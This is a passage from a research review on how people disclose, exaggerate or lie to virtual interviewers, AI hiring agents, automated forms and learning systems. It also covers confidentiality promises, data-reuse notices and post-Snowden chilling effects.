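A virtual interviewer might also draw out more than an anonymous form, because it can offer some warmth as well as privacy. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) tested this with members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The army screens returning troops for post-traumatic stress with three questions, about intrusive memories, avoidance and being constantly on guard. The Guard members answered these questions on an anonymous computer form, then talked to a virtual human that covered the same three topics in a longer conversation.

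The 24 guards with usable data reported an average of 0.79 symptoms to the virtual human and 0.33 on the form. Part of the gap may have come from the wording. On the form, guards reported whether an experience had been so frightening or upsetting that it caused a symptom in the past month. The virtual human asked, "Can you tell me about any times recently when you felt jumpy," which covers much milder experiences.

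In a second study, Lucas and colleagues worded the form's questions the same way as the virtual human's. The 126 service members and veterans reported an average of 1.21 symptoms in conversation and 1.05 on the form, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The whole difference came from people with few symptoms on a separate checklist, who averaged 0.53 in conversation and 0.17 on the form. The average for people with more symptoms was nearly the same in both.

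Lucas and colleagues suggest that the virtual human may detect people who hide their symptoms on forms. That could be true, but two features of the design would produce the same pattern. Everyone filled in the anonymous form first, so the conversation gave them a second chance to remember something. People who had reported almost nothing on the form could hardly report less in the conversation, so any inconsistency in their answers would raise their average.

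The team also counted symptoms differently in the two formats. On the form, people decided for themselves whether they had a symptom, while in the conversation they described their lives and two coders decided. One man said he tried to leave certain situations early and not to talk to certain people, and the coders counted this as avoidance. He might have answered no on a form without hiding anything, because he did not think of it as a symptom. Conversation may well be a better way to find people who need help, but it doesn't follow that they were more candid in it.

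### Interviewers that run on language models

Virtual humans like USC's chose from a library of prepared lines, while an interviewer that runs on a language model can respond to whatever a person says. Most research on language model interviewers so far concerns whether they work and whether people like them, which is weaker evidence about candor than the older experiments provide.

In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI interviewer called 104 members of a US survey panel. In the second of two rounds, 70 people picked up. The interviewer told them it was an AI and offered them the chance to stop, and 29 hung up during this introduction. Thirty finished the survey, which included questions about personal finances, crime and violence.

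Several days later, human interviewers called back and reached 24 of the people who had answered at least one question. Most said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with the AI as with a human, and six said they were more comfortable. These results leave out everyone who hung up on the AI, some of whom presumably did so because they didn't want to talk to one. Respondents also had to tell a human interviewer how they felt about human interviewers. More importantly, the callbacks measured comfort rather than disclosure, and the team had no comparison group that answered the same questions for a human.

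Leybzon and colleagues also noticed a couple of people who gave the same answer to a string of questions without waiting to hear each question in full. They suspect that people feel freer to do this with a machine, though their data can't confirm it. If they are right, the absence of a human listener has a drawback as well as a benefit, because people who don't fear being judged may also feel less obliged to make an effort.

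In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer questioned 15 university students aloud about how they used AI, and a researcher then asked each student what the interview had been like. Five said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel observed or judged. Others put in less effort, including one who said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers."

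The interviewer's technique may partly explain the shallow answers. Only 4.9 percent of its turns asked for an example or more detail. More than a quarter of the turns that asked a question asked several, despite an instruction to ask one at a time, and students often answered the first and forgot the rest. The interviewer also volunteered opinions, which gives people something to agree with. It told one student that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes" before asking about possible downsides.

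The interviews took place over Zoom, and a researcher stayed on the call throughout, sharing a screen and taking notes. Even the students who felt unobserved knew the researcher was there, since the researcher had introduced the session, but the researcher wasn't the one asking questions. This suggests that people may respond more to who seems to be asking than to who can hear. The study can't establish this, because it had only 15 students and its topic carries little shame. But chatbot users could easily make a similar mistake about who can see what they say, and some do tell chatbots more than they would like a researcher to keep, which is why *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested letting people edit their transcripts before submitting them.

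AI companies have started to use such interviewers too. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic Interviewer as a demonstration that an AI can interview people on a large scale and in many languages, and turn their answers into data that researchers can analyze. For a company that wants to know what users think, interviews have an advantage over logs because an interviewer can ask everyone the same question. But conducting many interviews does not show that the answers are candid. People may soften their criticism of a product when its maker asks for it, whether through a person or a program.

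### Job interviews

The largest experiments with AI interviewers come from hiring, where people have strong reasons to present themselves well. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The applicants were seeking entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the experiment randomized 67,056 applications, and the main comparison of AI with human interviewers covers 53,660 of them.

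Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that they were 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to still be working there after 30 days. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 80 percent chose the AI. Applicants reported gender discrimination half as often after an AI interview as after a human one.

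None of these figures measures candor. Reports of discrimination concern how applicants felt the interviewer treated them, and someone who feels fairly treated can still exaggerate her experience. Applicants may choose the AI because it is available at midnight. A higher offer rate shows that recruiters liked what they read or heard, but successful exaggeration would have the same effect.

Retention comes closest to a test of whether applicants were more honest with the AI. If they were more willing to tell it that they planned to leave soon, recruiters could reject them, and more of the people hired would stay. But a better-organized interview would have the same effect without any change in honesty, and Jabarian and Henkel favor this explanation. The AI's interviews were more consistent, and their transcripts contained more job-relevant information. Checking applicants' claims against employment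 records would help separate the two explanations.

These experiments provide more evidence about who is willing to be interviewed. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. This low rate is compatible with the 80 percent who chose the AI in the Philippines, because those applicants were choosing between two interviewers, while these could decide that an interview wasn't worth the time.

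Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, measured this loss with a comparison group. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so. Of those invited to a live video call with a human, 68 percent took part. Of those asked to record their answers with no interviewer of any kind, only 40 percent completed the interview. Women were less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, and many well-qualified applicants dropped out too.

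Avery and colleagues also told applicants in the recorded groups who would assess their answers. When they named an AI instead of the hiring team, completion fell by a further 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio alone lowered completion by 6 points, which was unlikely to be chance. Applicants seem to have cared somewhat about being seen, but not much about whether a person or a program would judge them. But completion rates measure only willingness to take part, and applicants who did record an interview may have described themselves quite differently to a program than to a recruiter.

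### What the experimenters changed

The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they changed different things.

| What changed | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a human is watching live | Gratch and colleagues | Modestly more fear and impression management |
| Whether the chat partner is called human | Public Health Post; Dolan | No difference in one experiment; more words to the "human" in the other |
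| Face | Pickard and Roster; Kang and Morie | Less disclosure to interviewers with faces in one; no overall difference in the other |
| Voice | Lind and colleagues | Kept the same throughout, so its own effect is unknown |
| Stakes | Lucas and colleagues | Slightly fewer symptoms on an official form than on an anonymous one; possibly chance |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of believing that a person is watching live. The USC experiment varied that belief directly, and its result agrees with the surveys, in which most of the computer's advantage came from removing the interviewer. The evidence on faces is weaker and less relevant to someone typing into a text box, though it may become more relevant as companies give their assistants faces and personalities.

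How speaking rather than typing affects disclosure is an open question, and it matters in practice because people can now do either with assistants. Anyone nearby can overhear speech, and speaking may also make the assistant seem more like a person. The AI telephone survey and the hiring experiments all used speech, but none compared it with typing the same answers to the same system.

Researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to stakes. The Colorado guards had also completed the army's official version of the stress questions, which goes into their military health records and can affect their careers. They reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on that version, compared with 0.33 on the anonymous form. With only 24 people, we can conclude almost nothing from a difference that small. Lucas and colleagues cite a much larger study by Warner and colleagues, in which troops who answered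 anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official screening had found. But those troops had volunteered for the anonymous survey, and people with symptoms may have been more likely to volunteer. In the hiring experiments, every applicant was trying to get a job, so we can't tell from them how AI or human interviewers would do when people have less to gain from a flattering answer.

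## Experiments on lying to machines and on training them

Most people in the survey and interview experiments had something embarrassing to disclose and little to gain by hiding it from a program. Behavioral economists have tested the opposite case, in which people can earn money by lying and nobody can prove that they lied.

### Cheating on coin tosses

In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018, published in Management Science in 2022), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche had 468 students in Zurich toss a coin ten times, typically at home, and report the results. A table showed whether heads or tails won on each toss, and each win paid 2 Swiss francs, about $2. A student who tossed five wins could report nine and earn 18 francs instead of 10.

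Some students reported their results to an experimenter on a Skype call without video, and others typed them to an experimenter in a Skype chat. A third group filled in an online form, and a fourth called an automated line that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. Students in every group answered "heads" or "tails," and the researchers promised not to ask about the results.

The researchers couldn't tell whether a particular student had lied, since an honest person occasionally tosses nine wins. But a fair coin wins half the time, so they could estimate how much a whole group cheated. Let *p* be the share of tosses that students report as wins, and *m* the share of losing tosses that they falsely report as wins. If nobody reports a win as a loss, then

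*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1.

In one group that used the form, students reported 62 percent wins. About 50 of every 100 tosses should have lost, but students reported only 38 losses, so they reported about 12 of the 50 losing tosses, or 24 percent, as wins. The group's true rate is known for coin tosses, but usually not for drinking or sex in surveys.

| How students reported | Tosses reported as wins | Losing tosses misreported |
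|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 53.5% and 54.0% in two rounds | 7.6% |
| Typed chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Automated voice line | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 62.0% and 61.3% in two rounds | 23.4% |

Students cheated about three times as much on the form as on a call. Speaking rather than typing made little difference, and callers still cheated when they heard a recorded voice. The team repeated the call and the form a year later with new students and got almost the same results.

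According to a summary from the University of Michigan School of Information, 9 percent of participants cheated with a person and 22 percent with a bot. Those figures match the share of losing tosses that students misreported, not the share of students who cheated. The 22 percent could mean that about a fifth of students lied about every loss, or that everyone lied about one loss in five. Some students clearly lied about every loss, since 7 percent of those using the form in the first round reported ten wins out of ten, which an honest person would get about once in a thousand attempts.

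Students mostly avoided such suspicious results when they reported to a person. Eight or more wins should occur by chance 5.5 percent of the time. Students reported them 8.4 percent of the time to a person and 20.9 percent of the time to a machine. Reports of six or seven wins were about equally common in both cases. Maréchal and colleagues conclude that people want to look honest and care less about this when no person takes the report.

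An experimenter had greeted the students who used a machine and knew their names, and they must have realized that the researchers would learn their totals, because the totals set their pay. Even so, students lied more when a person would only see the result later than when a person was there to receive it. The experiment at the University of Southern California also concerned a live listener, who made people more guarded.

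The two findings are consistent if people worry less about how they look when they have no live listener. That would make it easier both to admit something shameful and to lie for money. Maya might tell ChatGPT about her nightly bottle of wine to get better advice and, the same evening, enter "two glasses a week" on a life insurer's online form to get a cheaper policy.

In a second experiment, 380 new students tossed coins and reported the results, then chose whether to report another ten tosses through the form or in a call. About half chose the form. Students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose it for each additional win they had reported the first time. Some students who reported many wins were honest and lucky, so the link between dishonesty and choosing the form is probably stronger than this figure suggests. If customers behave the same way, a company that offers both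 a chatbot and a human agent will receive a disproportionate share of its false claims through the chatbot, even if the chatbot doesn't make anyone less honest.

### Experiments that found otherwise

Maréchal and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, by Abeler and colleagues and by Conrads and Lotz, that found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer. They object, correctly, that these studies changed both the presence of a person and the use of speech. But their own comparison of the call with the form also changed both, and it produced a large difference. Something else must explain the conflicting results, perhaps the participants, the stakes or chance.

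A machine that seems to notice what is going on may also discourage cheating. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes experiments by Petisca and colleagues and by Mol and colleagues in which people cheated less with a robot or digital avatar present than when alone, provided the machine signaled that it was aware of the situation, even if it could not intervene. These results are compatible with those of the Zurich experiment, which compared a machine with a person rather than with nobody. But Maréchal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a humanlike robot monitor reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did.

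The automated line in Zurich only played prompts. An AI assistant responds to what people tell it and can question an unlikely story, so in this respect it is more like the attentive robot. The Zurich results, from 2013 and 2014, may therefore overstate how readily people lie to a modern assistant.

### Looking analytical for an AI

People do care how a machine assesses them when the assessment decides whether they get something. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, most of whom applied for a real or imaginary job, college place or spot in a research pool. Those who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human to.

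One of the studies included a group who described themselves without being assessed. On a seven-point scale of how analytically they approach tasks, they averaged 5.42. People who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. Goergen and colleagues treat the unassessed group's answers as an approximation of the truth. If that is right, people exaggerated for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI.

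Many participants came back at least four days later, and some then faced the other kind of assessor. If an employer had accepted everyone who scored above 6, 27 percent of the applicants would have been accepted when assessed by the AI but not when assessed by the human. Some of them would have crossed the cutoff even with the same kind of assessor both times, since few people answer five questions exactly the same way twice. Even so, a modest average shift in scores could change who gets a job.

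Little is at stake when people describe themselves on a rating scale, so the team also set a task with consequences. They asked 1,789 people to rank four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each described them, and the ranking determined whether they could join a research pool. People ranked the analytical traits slightly higher when an algorithm assessed them than when a person did.

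The shift seems to come from a belief that AI favors logic over feeling. When asked to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, people described themselves much as they did to a human. When asked why an algorithm might focus on emotions and intuition, they ranked the analytical traits even lower than they did for a human. Participants were adapting to their own idea of how the algorithm would assess them, which may have been wrong.

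People chatting with an assistant are rarely competing for a place, so this result may not apply to them. But a user who thinks of ChatGPT as a logic machine might well describe a failing marriage as a dispute over chores and leave out how unhappy she is.

### Training an AI through the ultimatum game

People may also change what they do because a machine will *learn* from them. The most direct evidence comes from a bargaining exercise called the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the sum.

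In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants accepted or rejected an offer to split $10 in each of 24 rounds. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The training group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3), but the two groups did not differ on fair offers ($4 to $6).

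Those participants had a selfish reason to refuse low offers, since an AI that learned not to make such offers might offer them more in the later session, when the bonus rate would be three times as high. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told 107 people that only others would face the AI they trained. These people rejected unfair offers about as often as 127 people who expected to face it themselves, and both groups did so more often than 101 people who were told nothing about training. Both training groups also rejected more of the fair offers this time, mainly those of $4.

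Treiman and colleagues conclude that people will give up money to make AI fair, even for strangers, but the sums were tiny. The study paid participants 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly drawn round. Rejecting $3 therefore cost at most 15 cents, and with a 1 in 24 chance that the round would count, the expected cost was well under a cent. The researchers acknowledge that people might choose differently with more at stake.

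Another problem is that the researchers changed two things at once. In every round, the training group saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train an AI. The other group saw neither. The training group may have rejected low offers because an AI was learning, or because the webcam made them feel watched and they wanted to look principled. Maréchal and colleagues note that people were more generous and honest in some experiments when they saw a picture of watching eyes, but other experiments failed to reproduce the effect. The webcam may have had no effect here, but these experiments can't rule one out.

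The second experiment doesn't show whether the webcam picture or the knowledge that an AI would learn from their choices changed people's behavior, because both of its training groups saw the webcam. People training an AI for others behaved like people training it for themselves, as they would if the picture caused the change. A group that saw the webcam but knew that no AI would learn from its choices would have separated the two explanations.

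Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no difference in either experiment, which is unusual. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people treated AI partners worse than human ones in five games, including the ultimatum game. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. Treiman and colleagues showed each partner only as an anonymous icon, which may have made it easy to ignore whether the partner was an AI or a person.

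### Habit, intuition and attention

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When the researchers invited people back to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept up their changed behavior.

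Treiman and colleagues call this a habit. But someone who has refused $2 out of $10 several times may instead have decided that the offer is an insult, and may keep refusing it whether or not an AI is learning. In either case, a company could not assume that telling users it had stopped training would restore their original behavior.

Treiman and colleagues then asked whether people change their choices deliberately. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session, including their own. This reversed the selfish incentive, because accepting low offers would earn participants money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the team infers that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

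The experiments make a selfish plan unlikely. They are weaker evidence against deliberation, because someone who carefully decided that an AI should not accept unfair treatment would make the same choices as someone who rejected $2 in a flash of irritation. The researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 study about their motives, and Kool told the university that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences at all and "could just be taking the easy way out."

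Training an AI may also change people's behavior only if they pay attention to the fact that it is learning. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some participants choose whether to allow their data to train an AI for future participants, and whether to read an explanation of how this would work. Most allowed it, and most did not read the explanation. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

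This is some evidence against the idea that merely knowing about training changes people's choices. But participants chose whether to read the data notice, and people who read such notices may also be more likely to object to a bad deal, so reading may not have caused the refusals. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation produced about the same reading time and the same change in behavior as a brief one.

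If chatbot users behave similarly, most will click through a training notice and go on as before, while a minority will read it and may change what they write or how they rate replies. The company would then have data from two groups that behave differently and no record of which users are in each.

### Steering a recommender

People who use TikTok or Spotify have a more selfish reason to think about training, because their own behavior determines what they see or hear next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe the difference with a simple model. Let *U*(*Z*, *B*) be the enjoyment that a user gets from responding to item *Z* with behavior *B*, such as watching it or scrolling past. A naive user picks whatever gives the most enjoyment now. A strategic user tries to maximize the expected total over all the items to come,

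*U*(*Z*₁, *B*₁) + *U*(*Z*₂, *B*₂) + … + *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ),

because she believes that her response to one item affects which items follow.

Suppose a user gets 3 points of enjoyment from a cat video and 5 from a cooking video. She believes that watching one cat video will fill her next ten recommendations with cats, and that skipping it will bring ten cooking videos. She expects 3 + 30 = 33 points if she watches and 50 if she skips, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. A platform that treats the skip as a sign of dislike would be wrong.

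To test whether people do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analyzed the behavior of 657 people who used it. They told half that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. After a practice session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest neither. The player chose songs at random throughout, so nobody's behavior affected what they heard.

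People who thought the algorithm was tracking likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who thought it was tracking listening time. The first group may have taken the information as an instruction to click more. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time also gave fewer ratings than people who were told nothing, although the message did not mention ratings. A stronger reply is that people who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who did not, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds, although nobody had asked them to do either.

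The experiment shows that people give more feedback when they expect to benefit from it, but not that the feedback is false, since someone can rate twice as many songs and rate them all honestly. The evidence for misleading feedback comes from a survey afterwards, in which nearly half the participants described steering the algorithms they use in daily life. Some ignored songs or videos they liked so as not to get too many similar ones. Others used a private browsing mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. The survey question was whether people ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and it included examples. This wording suggested such behavior, so the true share may be lower.

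Users have less reason to steer a model through an assistant's thumbs-up button. One rating has little influence on a model trained on data from a very large number of people, and the user may never notice its effect. But if people will turn down money so that an AI treats strangers fairly, some may also rate replies with other users in mind.

### Distortion or instruction?

A student who reports a losing toss as a win has misreported a fact. It is less clear whether players misreport anything in the ultimatum game, because a person who rejects $2 has said nothing false. Treiman and colleagues treat the changed choices as a bias because those choices differ from the ones people make when no AI is learning. That view is right for a developer who wants to predict ordinary behavior. A bargaining program trained on these refusals would overestimate how often people turn down $2 and offer more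 than it needed to.

Another developer might want to know how the program *ought* to treat people. Someone who accepts $2 prefers it to nothing, but she may not think it a decent offer. Once she learns that her answer will shape what an AI offers others, she can use it to ask for better offers, though the only way to do so in the game is to refuse. The training group's choices are therefore more useful to this developer than the control group's. Similarly, when the user skips a cat video, her choice is a fairly accurate sign of what she wants to see next, even though it gives a false impression of whether she likes cats.

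This defense works only if the system interprets the signal as the person intended. In their 2023 study, Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants what the AI would learn from their choices. If a participant refused an offer to teach the AI to make better ones, the refusal would have a quite different effect on an AI that was learning to refuse. Users of an assistant face the same uncertainty. Someone who wants shorter replies may give a thumbs-down to a long but correct one, and a reward model trained on that click may learn that the content was bad.

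The people who steer a system also do not represent everyone who uses it. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and sexist, and in doing so they too were telling a system how they wanted it to act. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

To separate predictions from instructions, researchers could ask each participant whether she would accept $2 and, separately, what an AI should offer. If people who know about training still accept $2 but want the AI to offer $5, then the refusals in these experiments were probably messages to the developer. If they refuse the $2, knowing about training has changed what they are willing to accept.

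## Experiments on confidentiality, surveillance and data reuse

Players in the ultimatum game changed their choices when they knew an AI would learn from them, but they were never asked for anything private. People with something to hide might respond to the prospect of reuse by refusing to take part, avoiding certain subjects or giving false answers. Researchers can count refusals and track which subjects people avoid, but they can rarely tell whether an answer is false. They also often ask people what they would do if someone reused their data, and the answers are a poor guide to what people actually do.

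### Promises of confidentiality

Survey organizations usually promise not to reveal who gave which answers. If fear of exposure keeps people from answering, a stronger promise should help. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) tested this with a meta-analysis of the experiments on such promises. Stronger assurances improved response slightly when the questions were sensitive, but made no difference in general.

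In a census experiment, Dillman, Singer and Clark sent questionnaires to 30,000 American households and prominently displayed one of two confidentiality assurances. The choice of assurance did not significantly affect how many households completed the form, but a reminder that the law required an answer raised completion. The questionnaire was the short form of the 1990 census, which asked for little that most people would want to hide.

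Promises of confidentiality can also make people more worried about confidentiality and less likely to respond, according to experiments cited in *It's None of Their Damn Business* (2023), a history of privacy in the US census. An elaborate promise to protect the answers to a few dull questions may make people wonder what the danger is. The history says that experiments have found this effect consistently, which is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, which found an average effect of about zero. It also argues that Americans minded the government's prying more than the risk that their answers would leak, an objection that a promise of confidentiality would not address.

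Other people don't believe the promise of confidentiality. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) reviewed focus groups from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Participants repeatedly doubted that the Census Bureau kept answers confidential, and feared that government agencies would share them. In a few of the studies, people said they lied about things they did not want to divulge. Mayer notes that such small groups can't show how common these attitudes are. Lying would not show up in response rates, because people who lie on a form still return it.

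The information a form requests may matter more than the wording of its confidentiality promise. *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* describes a randomized test in which a request for a Social Security number lowered the mail response rate by 3.4 percentage points. A Social Security number would make it easy to match a household's answers with other government records. People may also have found the request intrusive, regardless of how they expected the government to use the number.

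In an early interview experiment by Singer, people assured of absolute confidentiality were less likely than the other groups to skip the questions that most often went unanswered, all of which were about behavior. But the assurance had no large or consistent effect on the quality of the answers. Promises of confidentiality seem to affect whether people answer a sensitive question more than how well they answer it.

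### Warnings about exposure

Couper, Singer and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, told people how likely the promise of confidentiality was to fail. They began by having thousands of volunteers each read eight invitations to imaginary surveys and rate from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to take part. Some invitations gave the chance that someone would connect the person's name with their answers, and a harm that might follow. One asked readers to imagine they had cheated on a partner, who might find out and leave.

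A one-in-ten chance of exposure lowered the average rating by about half a point for surveys on work or leisure and by about 0.7 points for surveys on sex or money. The topic had a much larger effect, with ratings about three points lower for sex and money than for work and leisure, even when the invitation mentioned no risk. Volunteers who had just answered questions about privacy gave ratings about 0.4 points lower, regardless of the stated risk.

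The team then mailed a real survey to 8,000 Americans and counted how many people returned it. The cover letter came in 20 versions, which combined four topics with five descriptions of the risk and the possible harms.

| What the letter said | Sex | Money | Leisure | Work | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 chance of exposure, with possible harms | 16.4% | 15.7% | 34.8% | 28.8% | 24.0% |
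| 1 in 10 chance, no harms listed | 25.8% | 20.7% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 31.9% |
| 1 in a million chance, with possible harms | 23.5% | 15.5% | 46.1% | 29.9% | 28.7% |
| 1 in a million chance, no harms listed | 23.5% | 18.9% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 29.9% |
| Nothing about risk or harm | 22.3% | 20.1% | 36.7% | 35.2% | 28.6% |

People who were told only that there was a one-in-ten chance of exposure returned the questionnaire at least as often as people who were told nothing about risk. Listing harms lowered the response rate to about 26 percent, compared with 31 percent among people who read only about the risk. Letters that combined a high risk with specific harms drew about one-sixth fewer replies than letters that mentioned neither.

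The letters made no difference to how many questions respondents skipped. Couper and colleagues did not check the answers against any record, so the letters could have made people less truthful without anyone noticing.

If chatbot users react in the same way, ordinary privacy notices will deter few of them. A notice that reviewers may read some chats describes the risk only in general terms. Maya wouldn't learn from it that her husband could find out about the wine or that a lawyer could quote her in a custody dispute. A news story about someone whose chats came out in court would make those risks clear to her, so it might change what she types far more than the notice does.

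### Telling participants that others will get their data

Researchers increasingly publish their study data for others to check or reuse, so they have a practical reason to ask whether participants object.

Cummings, Zagrodney and Day (2015), in *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate*, recruited people through social media for what looked like a personality study. They randomly gave each person either a standard consent form or one that also said the data might go into a public repository. Nobody clicked "do not consent," and people who read about the repository were no more likely to drop out than those who didn't. Yet when the researchers asked directly about such policies at the end, 24.1 percent said one would make them less likely to take part, and 25.6 percent said more likely.

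People may not have read the form, which is a simpler explanation than that they worry about reuse in theory but accept it in practice. Of those whose form mentioned the repository, 53.1 percent were unsure whether it had. In a small follow-up, people spent an average of 26 seconds on a form of about 500 words. To read all of it in that time, they would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute.

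The zero refusals are also weaker evidence than they seem. Of the 906 people who opened the link, only 278 counted as participants. Some of the others may have closed the page when they saw the consent form, which amounts to refusing, but the comparison between the two forms doesn't include them.

*Psychometrics Anonymous* (Eberlen, Nicaise and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people answer differently when told that their anonymous data will be public. In two experiments, with 193 people on a Brussels campus and 543 online, some consent forms said that the data would be public and others said that nobody else would see them. Participants completed a personality test and a social desirability scale. They also estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after seeing a figure that was too high or too low, which usually pulls people's guesses toward it. To catch careless answers,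 the researchers included items that an attentive person would not get wrong.

The notice had no effect on any of these. In the campus experiment, the personality scores were about 12 times as likely if the notice had no general effect as if it had one. Only one person on campus refused to take part, after reading the form that said the data would be public.

These are good results for researchers who want to share personality scores. They are weaker evidence about secrets, because participants were promised anonymity in both forms and were asked for little that could hurt anyone. Eberlen and colleagues also kept participants who did not remember the data policy. This was sensible, since participants in ordinary studies forget such policies too, but it means the experiment measured the effect of putting a notice in a form rather than the effect of expecting reuse.

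*Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (Murdoch, Simon and colleagues, 2014) covers much more painful subjects. The researchers mailed questionnaires about sexual assault, childhood abuse and mental health to 324 men who had served in the US military around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress. One randomly chosen group got a questionnaire with a visible identifying code. The second group's code was on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival. The third group returned the questionnaire in an unmarked envelope and mailed a coded postcard separately, so nobody could identify a man from his questionnaire or its envelope.

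Reports of abuse did not rise from the first group to the third, as they should have if privacy makes people more honest. The share of men who reported sexual abuse ranged from 13.6 to 33.3 percent and was highest in the middle group. Response rates were similar in all three groups, from 56.0 to 63.3 percent.

Murdoch and colleagues suggest that the privacy conditions may have changed who answered rather than how honestly they answered. Suppose that 20 of every 100 men have suffered abuse. Under one condition, 10 of those 20 and 46 of the other 80 reply. Under another, 18 of the 20 and 45 of the 80 reply. If everyone tells the truth, the survey finds a rate of 18 percent under the first condition and 29 percent under the second, although the response rates differ by only seven points. This is a problem for any study that treats more admissions as a sign of candor, including many of the survey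 experiments on computers. In this trial, though, only about 65 men replied in each group, and neither explanation predicts that the middle group would report the most, so chance may account for much of the result.

### Searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed PRISM, a program through which the agency collected data from internet companies. Millions of people learned at about the same time that the government might see what they did online, which gave researchers a natural experiment on chilling effects. A chilling effect is a drop in lawful speech or searching caused by the belief that someone is watching.

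*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles. Penney chose articles that matched terrorism-related terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack," from a list of words that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles drew 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. A separate group of 415 people rated how privacy-sensitive the topics were.

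Comparing average views before and after June 2013 would be misleading if traffic was already falling. Penney therefore fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. In its simplest form, this analysis describes the views in month *t* as

views = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *t*₀)*D*,

where *t*₀ is the month of the disclosures and *D* is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The number *c* is the immediate jump or drop, and *d* is the change in the slope. If the earlier trend predicts 2.5 million views for June and the second line starts at 1.75 million, the immediate drop is 30 percent.

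The actual drop in views was about that large. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) reports a drop of over 30 percent, and Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports nearly 30 percent. Citizen Lab adds that views fell further for topics raters considered especially private, as expected if privacy was the reason.

Penney ran the same analysis on all Wikipedia articles to check whether the drop was part of a general decline. That comparison can't rule out a loss of interest in terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have sent unusually many readers to articles about terrorism just before the disclosures. A return to normal would then look like a chilling effect, although it would not explain why the most private topics lost the most readers.

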